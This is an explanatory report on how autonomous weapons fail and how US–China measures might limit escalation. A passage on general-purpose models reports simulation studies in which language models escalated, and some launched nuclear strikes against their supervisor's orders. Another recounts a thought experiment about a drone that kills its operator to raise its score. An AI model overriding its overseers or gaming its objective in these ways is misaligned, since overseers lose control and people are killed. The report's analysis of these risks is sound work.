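# Autonomous weapons acting outside human control, and US–China efforts to manage the risk

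## What autonomous weapons are and why the United States and China worry about them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The American military has used nearly the same definition since 2012, in a directive whose current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Countries have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

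The United States and China are both building large forces of uncrewed ships and aircraft, and their crewed forces already come close to each other in the western Pacific. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The fear is that an autonomous weapon attacks something its commanders never meant it to attack, and that the other side mistakes the attack for a deliberate one. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese government paper that lists strategic miscalculation and conflict escalation among the risks of military AI. On the American side, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that each navy would gain so much by firing first that a misunderstanding could spread faster than in earlier crises.

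Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue between experts outside government whose ideas may inform governments (diplomats call this Track II). The two teams found that they needed parallel glossaries to understand each other. The American glossary (Brookings, 2024) uses "loss of control" for any AI system that people can no longer direct or oversee, including one that deceives them. For weapons, it is more useful to limit the term to a weapon that acts outside its commander's intention or no longer responds to orders.

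### Drones, software that advises, and weapons that choose

An uncrewed system is a ship, aircraft or vehicle with nobody aboard, and many such systems are not autonomous. China's GJ-11 is a stealth attack drone with a take-off weight of more than ten tonnes. According to *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, operators control the entire flight from a cabin on the ground, which makes the GJ-11 a remotely piloted aircraft. Remotely piloted and autonomous drones differ mostly in software, so a foreign navy has little way of telling from the outside which kind it is facing, a point CNAS makes about uncrewed platforms generally.

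A second group of systems advises commanders, who give the orders, and does not fire weapons itself. In 2026 the US military introduced AI tools of this kind for managing battles and helping choose targets. The Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025) announced them in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*.

Some analysts think this boundary will not hold. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, points out that the American definition depends on what the human does and does not specify what the machine is made of. Software that gathers sensor data, assigns a target to a drone and orders the strike would meet the definition, even though it has no warhead. The paper recommends that the directive cover such software explicitly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions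 Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller change because people already confuse the existing categories. The dispute concerns software that gives the order itself. Under either approach, a system is an adviser as long as a commander still makes a real decision about each strike.

### Where the human stands

Weapons designers and lawyers usually sort these systems by the position of the person.

In the first arrangement, usually called "human in the loop", a human approves each attack or at least picks the target. For example, a crew on the ground flies the American MQ-9 Reaper drone over a satellite link and decides when to fire. Guided missiles that steer themselves to a target after launch also count, because a person chose the target.

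Supervised autonomy, or "human on the loop", means that the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode in which its computer identifies incoming threats and launches interceptors while the crew watches. A weapon in this mode counts as autonomous under the American definition because it attacks unless someone intervenes.

When the human is "out of the loop", nobody can approve or stop a particular attack. Among well-known systems, Israel's Harpy comes closest to this. It is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to hit, and it searches for signals from enemy radars. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, but not the individual radar.

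The categories have been untidy for decades. CNAS lists the Patriot and the Aegis naval air-defence system as semi-autonomous, although both fit the description of supervised autonomy when in automatic mode. A crew member can thus change a weapon's category by changing a setting. The think tank's list also includes CAPTOR, an American mine that releases a torpedo at passing submarines. It needs no human decision at the moment of attack, but the Pentagon's directive does not cover mines. CNAS considers the Harpy and the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile likely to meet some governments' definitions of an autonomous weapon already.

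People also disagree about how much human involvement is enough. Many campaigners and governments speak of "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much human judgement the use of force must involve. In Brookings' version, operators make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the target and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful, and can control the weapon effectively because of its design, its testing and their training. US policy asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires a human to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it by hand.

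The evidence is limited for the case people most often cite as the first autonomous attack on human beings. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described fighting in 2020 in which forces allied with the Tripoli government pursued retreating fighters of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made quadcopter with an explosive charge, among the weapons in use, and said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel documented the drone's presence in Libya, but it did not show that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target there or link any particular death to one.

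### Why armed forces want autonomy

The most practical reason for autonomy is that a remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link to its operator, which jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut. Most drones then crash or drift off course, according to CSIS. In a war between the United States and China, each side would probably try to disrupt the other's communications from the start, so CNAS expects both to need some autonomy to keep their uncrewed forces useful. It also expects any self-imposed limits to give way in large-scale combat. No war between two such forces has tested this forecast.

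The number of drones in use is another reason to make them autonomous. CSIS reports that a typical strike by one first-person-view drone (a small drone that a pilot steers through its camera) in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Staffing every drone this way becomes impossible at some point, and software is the obvious substitute. It is less clear how far software has already replaced people. The article states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, with Russia's V2U the nearest, but a few pages later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

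Speed matters most in defence, where a crew may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but planners now cite it as a reason for autonomy in attack as well. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the passage describes what planners think they may need in the future.

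Uncrewed aircraft also keep crews out of danger. After the United States lost an F-15E over Iran on 2 April 2026, rescuing its two-person crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. Chinese state television likewise says that the uncrewed GJ-11 spares pilots from dangerous attacks on ground targets. But *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) argues that when fewer soldiers can die, leaders face less political resistance to launching risky operations.

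### What the two forces were buying and fielding in 2025 and 2026

As part of the American build-up, the Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with about $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 it asked Congress for roughly $54 billion for the group, about 240 times as much, the law blog Inside Government Contracts reported.

Much of that money would buy things other than autonomous weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* lists what looks like the same sum, $53.6 billion, under a programme named Drone Dominance. The sum includes $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defence against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". Drone Dominance began in December 2025 with a plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or around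 $3,000 each.

In April 2026 U.S. Southern Command, the US headquarters for Latin America, announced its own unit for autonomous warfare (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole military, to be led by a four-star commander. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it will have some of the powers of a separate service, because Hegseth thinks the normal purchasing system is too slow for the technology. The target date is 1 October 2027, but the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). DIU, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, says in *Autonomous Warfare* that the purpose is to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass".

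Two weeks later, on 14 October, Hegseth asked for about $50 billion more and spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions in later years. The Vanguard USA's *Hegseth seeks $50B to scale up autonomous weapons* notes that Congress had not approved the money and that it is unclear from the budget documents whether the request overlaps with the earlier one.

Public evidence on China comes largely from state media footage and what the Pentagon chooses to publish. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, which FDD (2025) summarised in December, describes growing efforts to build AI into uncrewed systems and to train drones alongside human operators. The Pentagon judges that China is still working out the concepts for what Chinese strategists call "intelligentized" warfare (quoted in California Insider, *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's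 Military*).

Films released since then show steady progress. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released a video of a GJ-11 flying in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and an electronic-warfare aircraft. In March 2026 state television gave the first full demonstration of Atlas, a system that launches a swarm of drones from a ground vehicle, according to Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026). China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), a video from August, shows army drones finding and striking an uncrewed boat that the site describes only as unidentified. In late October the GJ-21, the naval version of the GJ-11, took off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan*, according to Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability*. The newspaper also mentions a large reconnaissance drone on a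 "deterrence patrol" over Scarborough Shoal (Huangyan Dao in Chinese), a South China Sea reef that the Philippines also claims.

By November 2026, fighter pilots in the command responsible for that sea were practising with simulated drone wingmen, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to fighter pilot training*.

It is unclear what share of the American and Chinese uncrewed forces is autonomous, although the scale of both forces is reasonably clear. Chinese state television chooses which footage to show, and a demonstration does not prove that China has a working force. In an article that Liang reports, a research institute of CETC, a Chinese state electronics company, said that hundreds of drones in the air together may look impressive without being effective in combat. American budgets do not show how many weapons can choose their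 own targets. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior US officials have not publicly confirmed that the country is developing fully autonomous weapons, though US policy does not forbid them.

### How a conflict grows, and what rivals can do about it

Escalation is an increase in the scale or intensity of a conflict, and it can come about in several ways.

Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody ordered. On the night of 24 August 1940, German bomber crews hit central London by mistake. Churchill responded with a raid on Berlin, and in September Germany began its sustained bombing of London. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect the planners did not foresee. When American-led forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Washington did not expect China to enter the war, but within weeks those forces were fighting Chinese troops. In deliberate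 escalation, a government foresees the effect and acts anyway. Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917 knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war.

Sacks separates accidental from inadvertent escalation, while the Brookings glossary puts both under "unintentional escalation". The distinction is useful for autonomous weapons because they could cause either. If a drone fires on the wrong ship, that is an accident. If a government sends out a swarm as a warning and its rival takes it for the start of an attack, the government has escalated inadvertently. The London example also shows how quickly one kind of escalation can lead to another, since the raid on Berlin was deliberate.

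Rivals can take some steps against this short of disarmament. Confidence-building measures are steps, usually non-binding, that make each side's conduct easier for the other to interpret. CNAS groups the traditional ones into exchanges of information, visits by observers or inspectors, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on what forces may do. A crisis channel, which serves the same purpose, is a standing link with agreed staff and procedures for emergency messages. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set one up for AI incidents. Lonergan stresses that such steps do not change the balance of power. The September agreement also did not include verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is complying.

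Each of these measures depends on governments finding out what has happened and explaining it in time. They might not be able to do so if an American or Chinese weapon does something nobody ordered while the two forces are close together.

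## How a single autonomous weapon goes wrong

An autonomous weapon repeats a short cycle while it operates. Its sensors collect data, and its software detects objects in the data, classifies them and checks them against rules that people set beforehand. If the rules allow an attack, the weapon attacks, then reports the result if it has a working link. Each step relies on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can carry through to the attack.

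A small drone can already run most of this cycle. In January 2026 a drone from BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA programme flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range and located several objects. Its software, from the Swedish company Scaleout, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable target, and the drone flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people had set the mission's limits and started it with the push of a button. A pilot stood by on a continuous link but did not intervene. A battlefield would be less quiet than the test range, and in many cases the drone would have no continuous link to a pilot.

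### What can fail at each step

Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed boat to patrol a stretch of sea and attack enemy missile boats. The boat's cameras and radar first have to produce a usable picture. Spray, glare and fog degrade that picture, and an error in the boat's estimate of its own position shifts the calculated position of everything it detects.

Next the software has to separate objects from the background. It may report a vessel where there is only a wave, or fail to detect a small fishing boat. Missed detections can also be dangerous, because the software cannot hold fire to avoid hitting a boat it has not detected.

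Classification usually produces a label and a score, for example "missile boat, 0.9". Designers set a threshold score above which the weapon may treat the label as correct. A lower threshold leads to more attacks on the wrong vessels but fewer missed targets. The score can also mislead, because recognition software can give high scores to objects unlike anything it has processed before. Misclassification is an old problem. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

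The rule check compares the result with the boat's orders, which might cover the patrol area, hours of operation, permitted targets and minimum distance from civilian ships. If the boat's position reading is off by ten kilometres, the boat can pass the patrol-area check while well outside the area.

During the attack, the target may move, the guidance may fail or another ship may cross the line of fire. Afterwards the boat should report what it did. If the report is false or never arrives, its commander may not know that an attack has taken place, let alone explain it to anyone else.

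Six kinds of cause can produce these errors, and real accidents often involve more than one.

### Conditions unlike those in training or testing

To make modern software recognise a missile boat, engineers show a neural network thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its labels match theirs, rather than writing a description of the boat. The network works well on pictures like those in the training set, but it can be brittle, meaning its performance drops sharply on other pictures, even when a person would consider the difference irrelevant.

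*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples of a weapon failing in conditions it wasn't trained or tested for. In the first, a targeting model that learned from vehicles in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In the second, which is less obvious, an army trains a weapon on data from many climates but tests it only in temperate Europe. After each test, engineers tune the software to do better there, and no one notices that its performance in tropical or East Asian settings is getting worse. The weapon could pass all its trials and still fail in the South China Sea.

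An autonomous weapon may have gone wrong in combat during the Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city, 14 kilometres from the front, with no radio link to their operators. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises its findings. On the final approach, one drone's software selected the target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. Instead of the tanks, it hit a wall of a nearby block of flats, and the blast killed three people who had taken shelter there.

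The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station. A drone expert from the Kharkiv Aviation Institute said the developers had trained the system in virtual reality, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Real streets differ from simulated ones in many ways, so brittleness is a plausible but unproven explanation, as a simple steering fault could have had the same result.

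Older kinds of software have trouble with unfamiliar conditions too. The American defence company Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and Russian jamming could disrupt flight plans (*U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*). Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at first and that an updated model, delivered in December 2023, had solved them.

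### Deception of sensors

An enemy can also create misleading conditions on purpose. The easiest sensor to deceive is often the satellite-navigation receiver. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, so a drone loses track of its position. Spoofing sends false signals that make the drone calculate the wrong position (WTOP News, *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone*, 2026). Spoofing is harder for the drone's software to handle because no signal appears to be missing.

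Within about 48 hours in late March 2026, during Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russian ports, Ukrainian drones came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Officials and analysts named Russian jamming and spoofing as a likely cause, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Small navigation errors also grow over long distances, and some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory.

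By late November, 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace during the year and six had crashed there. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia in that time. He listed human or technical errors in the drones' settings as possible causes of the incursions, along with Russian air defence. In a statement carried by ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026), Herem said nobody could give a substantiated reason why one drone, which had already crossed Lithuania and Latvia, left its course on 11 November.

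People in Ukraine had chosen the ports as targets, so a diverted drone mostly just crashed elsewhere. An autonomous weapon using a false position might start searching for targets in the wrong country's waters.

An enemy can also deceive the classifier. Inflatable tanks have fooled human pilots for generations, and researchers have designed patterns that make a neural network mislabel objects any person would recognise. Unlike ordinary camouflage, a pattern that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software.

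### A lost link and the behaviour it triggers

Designers have to decide in advance what an uncrewed weapon does when its radio link fails. It can return home, wait, shut down, destroy itself or continue its mission. None of these is safe in every situation. A drone needs to know its position to return home, and the enemy may be jamming satellite navigation too. A boat carrying explosives will drift with them on board if it shuts down. If a weapon continues its mission, nobody can recall it while the link is down.

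On 5 June 2026 a Ukrainian naval drone carrying explosives blew up in the Romanian port of Constanța. Ukraine had lost control of it and three others a day earlier, probably because of Russian electronic warfare, according to *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Popescu, 2026). Ukraine had warned Romania that the drone was adrift, and Romanian media said that the authorities were inspecting it when it exploded. *Ukraine claims drone ended up near Romanian coast after Russian jamming* (Butun, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian navy blamed Russian jamming, while the Russian embassy called any link to Moscow "completely groundless".

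In May fishermen found a six-metre boat carrying about 100 kilograms of explosive off the Greek island of Lefkada, far from the Black Sea. Its engine was still running, according to Antena 3's *O dronă marină cu explozibili a fost descoperită de pescari într-o peșteră*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. The coast guard blew it up. Ukraine later attributed the boat's presence to circumstances caused by Russian aggression, a much vaguer explanation than it gave Romania, as SRF's *Seedrohnen vor Rumänien und Griechenland* (2026) points out. Ukraine's naval drones are mostly remote-controlled, so these incidents are failures of uncrewed systems in general. An autonomous boat can go astray in the same way, and its software can still select targets.

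On land, jamming has pushed the Russian and Ukrainian armies towards weapons that can continue an attack after losing the link to their operator. With what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, an operator picks the target and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if the link fails. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit what was probably a Russian tank this way after its link failed, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). The operator got the intended result, but could not have called off the attack in those last seconds if the vehicle had turned out to be an ambulance.

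Ukrainian specialists found that Russian V2U drones recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need to control them. Because such a drone has no link to an operator, it has no fallback behaviour for a lost connection.

China is working on the same problem. In January 2026, state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones. A researcher at China's National University of Defence Technology said that an algorithm lets the drones plan their own flight paths when an enemy jams them. The broadcast is the only evidence that this works, and planning a path is a much smaller step than choosing a target.

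### Hostile takeover

In a takeover, an enemy sends commands that the weapon accepts as coming from its owner. This is harder than jamming or spoofing because the attacker has to defeat the encryption on the link, steal the keys, or get into the control station or the software supply chain. It is also more useful to the attacker, who might be able to aim the weapon.

Heorhii Tykhyi, a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesperson, has accused Russia of deliberately redirecting drones into the Baltic states (Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, 2026). If so, Russia could have done this with false navigation signals, without taking over the drones' controls. In March it was still unclear whether Russia was steering the drones or only protecting its ports, and Western officials described the incidents as accidents. The best-known older case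 is equally unclear. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 stealth drone and said its forces had brought it down electronically, while US officials blamed a malfunction.

So takeover is the least well documented of the six causes. The lack of documentation doesn't make the risk negligible, because a successful attacker would have good reason to keep quiet and a victim might never find out. One of the US Navy's accidents in 2025 showed how much harm a single accepted message can do, although the message didn't come from an attacker.

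### Software and mechanical faults

Most faults in autonomous weapons are the ordinary faults of new machines. In January 2025, one of Anduril's Ghost X drones spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at an exercise in Germany, which the company attributed to a rotor problem. In November, an American military plane released one of Anduril's Altius drones over Florida, and the drone fell 8,000 feet nose first into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test shortly afterwards. Anduril called the failures isolated examples among hundreds of tests. Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from these crashes.

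The US Navy's trouble with drone boats in 2025 is more instructive because it involved several systems and companies at once. The boats were part of the Pentagon's push for autonomous fleets, which officials see as a way to slow a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait. Replicator, a $1 billion programme that began in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025.

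In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and went idle, as they were apparently programmed to do. That is a sensible response to a fault in one boat, but here it left 30 boats stopped where other vessels in the exercise could hit them. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But four sailors warned of extreme risk in a follow-up report and complained that company representatives had misguided the military, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes.

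On 23 June, support vessels were towing several GARC drone boats, made by BlackSea Technologies, out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The drones' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. The journalist Katrina Manson describes the accident that followed in *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). One drone, which ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris, lurched forward with its autonomy mode on. Still tied to its towboat, it sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain could not take control of it. The towboat capsized and threw the captain into the water, and the drone turned and came back at speed. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third boat pulled the first captain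 out. The incident lasted three minutes, and nobody was seriously hurt.

The Navy at first said only that the boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy would not say whether a person or a malfunction had produced the command. According to Manson, an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris said that the operator did not work for the company. The Navy halted the activity for a safety review. Engineers then added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons.

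In July, at another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it from the right at high speed, flew over its deck and landed in the water on the other side. One boat was made by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic. Video of the collision shows the moving boat hitting a wave just before it rides up onto the stalled one, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The Navy has not published an explanation of why the second boat did not avoid a stationary object in front of it.

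Reuters reported in August 2025 that software failures and human error together caused both the June and July accidents. A person with direct knowledge said that communication had broken down between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. In this familiar kind of engineering problem, each part may work in its own tests but the combination fails. DIU, the Pentagon office that had bought the technology, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. The Navy office that buys the boats came under review, partly because of the setbacks.

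Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline instead of thousands. Manson writes that the program's creators were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. That caution is probably the main reason the accidents of 2025 killed nobody, though they damaged boats and hurt careers.

### Rules followed exactly but written badly

The mistaken message left the boat in Channel Islands Harbor free to move, but the boat pulled so hard because of a separate rule. In autonomy mode, it had to stay at least 80 metres from every other object. That rule is reasonable at sea, but the tow rope held the boat closer than that to the towboat from the moment the mode came on. The boat could comply only by getting away, so it pulled against the rope. The designers had evidently assumed that nobody would switch on autonomy mode during a tow, so the rule made no exception for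 one.

The rule explains the boat's dash forward and perhaps its swerving, but Manson says the charge back towards the towboat remains unexplained. Even in this case, the clearest documented example of a badly written rule, something else seems to have gone wrong too.

Rules for using force could have similar gaps. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon patrolling a border that treats warning shots as an attack and fires back. A soldier would normally know the difference from the situation, but a programmer has to foresee it and express it in terms of what the sensors measure, such as where the rounds land.

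In 2023 an American Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator because the operator kept forbidding attacks. The story spread worldwide, but the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton explained that it was a thought experiment (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). The story illustrates a real problem with badly written goals, since software that learns by maximising a score can find ways to raise it that its designers never wanted, but it is not evidence that a weapon has done so.

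### Errors that engineers can trace and errors they cannot

Investigators quickly found the mistaken command behind the June accident. Anduril found a software fault that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, corrected it and flew the drone two days later, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. In both cases, engineers could trace the failure to a particular message or piece of code, change it and repeat the test to see whether the fault had gone.

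A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and when it makes an error, usually no single number is the cause. Suppose a network labels a ferry as a missile boat. Engineers can replay the images to confirm the error, add pictures of ferries to the training data, and check that the network now labels this ferry correctly. But they may not learn which feature of the ferry caused the error, so they cannot be sure which other ships the network would mislabel. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that people may not be able to audit the basis of such decisions with high confidence. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that research on the inner workings of networks has not yet produced conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

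The lack of antennas in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage proved little, because a drone without them might simply have followed a programmed route. An unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer persuaded the Ukrainian specialists, who could read from it terrain images and the categories of object that the software was trained to attack. Accounts differ on which drones the hardware came from. Hindustan Times describes it as part of the July attack, while Rzeczpospolita writes that the New York Times reporters saw it in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. If the Polish account is right, part of the case about the fatal drone depends on its similarity to others. The list of categories shows what the developers wanted the drone to hit, but not why the software selected one object in one frame of video.

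Failures can also be hard to explain for reasons other than opacity. The drone's entry into Estonia on 11 November remains unexplained, although the possible causes Herem lists are all conventional. Engineers who could trace an error in a laboratory may be unable to do so when the evidence is scattered over a forest or lying on the seabed.

### What general-purpose models change

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, are entering military systems mainly through software for planning and command. Fujimoto and Benz describe defence contractors that already sell applications for assigning tasks to drones and proposing attacks, and that have partnered with leading AI companies. Anthropic, a leading AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The software in a cheap attack drone is usually much simpler. It recognises one or a few kinds of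 object and runs on a small computer, such as the Nvidia module in the Russian drones, which starts at $249.

A better model would make no difference to many of the failures above, because it cannot restore a jammed link or repair a rotor. It might help with others, for instance by comparing the position given by satellite navigation with the coastline in view, or by taking account of a tow rope that no programmer had thought of.

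The larger change comes before launch, when a general-purpose model may choose the search area or the type of target. If it chooses wrongly, a weapon that works perfectly will carry out the error. Orders in ordinary language also leave details for the model to fill in. "Keep intruders away from the convoy" could mean warning them by radio or firing a torpedo at them, and the people who gave the order may not learn which interpretation the model used until it acts.

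There is some evidence that models fill such gaps badly. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for imaginary countries, choosing between actions such as trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree, in some runs suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Fujimoto and Benz, who summarise the experiment, also cite a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Some of these launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. Both studies used simulations rather than real military systems, and their models are now well behind the best ones, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail in a military role. They are still a good reason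 to test a model in the role it will have.

### Loss of control and reckless use

A terrible result can happen without a loss of control, but both boat incidents involved one. The boat in Channel Islands Harbor did something nobody intended, and the towboat's captain had no way to take control of it. The boats that drifted towards Romania no longer responded to orders.

The Zaporizhzhia strike was different. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, attributes it to full autonomy, while Salon's article describes a less comprehensive form, since people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the exact point to hit. Under either description, the drone seems to have done what its operators wanted until the last moments. They had sent an experimental weapon that they could not recall to attack a petrol station in a city. The drone missed because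 of a malfunction, but the plan itself endangered the people nearby, and a direct hit on propane tanks might have killed more of them.

Loss of control and reckless use can overlap. Suppose a commander sends a barely tested weapon into a crowded strait and it sinks a ferry that nobody wanted sunk. The weapon was out of control, and the commander was reckless to send it. The survivors and their government would see only the attack. To learn why it happened, they would need the weapon's software and records, which would be either in the wreckage or held by the side that launched it.

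## Why testing and human supervision miss failures

Armed forces guard against faulty autonomous weapons mainly by testing them before deployment and having a person watch them in use. Both safeguards work reasonably well against frequent faults. Rare faults are harder to catch, and a single wrongful attack between nuclear-armed rivals may be enough to start a crisis.

### What a clean test record proves

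Suppose a navy tests an uncrewed boat in 1,000 encounters with civilian vessels, and the boat never attacks. The navy still can't conclude that it never will. If the boat attacks wrongly in a fraction p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Winkler, Smith and Fryback call this the Rule of Three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* and describe it as very accurate when n is large.

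After 1,000 clean trials, the navy can say with 95 percent confidence only that the boat fails in fewer than about 0.3 percent of encounters. If the true rate is 0.3 percent and the fleet meets 2,000 civilian vessels in a year, the navy should expect about six wrongful attacks, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.997^2000, or 99.8 percent. The true rate may well be much lower, but the trials cannot rule out a rate at which the fleet would almost certainly attack a civilian vessel within the year.

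Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. At one trial every ten minutes, around the clock, this would take nearly six years. If the boat fails once, the total rises to about 470,000 trials. Engineers can justify a lower estimate with fewer trials if they know a lot about similar weapons, as they might with a new version of an old torpedo, but they know much less about a newly trained neural network. Simulation can supply millions of encounters, but the boat may behave differently at sea than it does in the simulation.

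The arithmetic is also valid only if the trials are independent. A thousand trials on one range in one calm week are not, because they all test the boats in much the same conditions. The boats also share software, so if low sun makes one of them mistake a ferry for a missile boat, it will probably do the same to every boat that meets a ferry in that light. Many boats may therefore fail at once. In a harmless example from May 2025, 30 US Navy drone boats went idle together.

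An enemy can look for inputs that fool the software and then use them every time, so a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs doesn't show how often the weapon will fail in combat against that enemy. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that opponents will exploit machine-learning weapons in this way.

Each software update produces a slightly different weapon, so strictly speaking the count of trials without a failure restarts at zero. Certification does not yet account for this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that current procedures grew out of those for conventional weapons and offer little clarity about what standards an AI system should meet.

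### What gets in a supervisor's way

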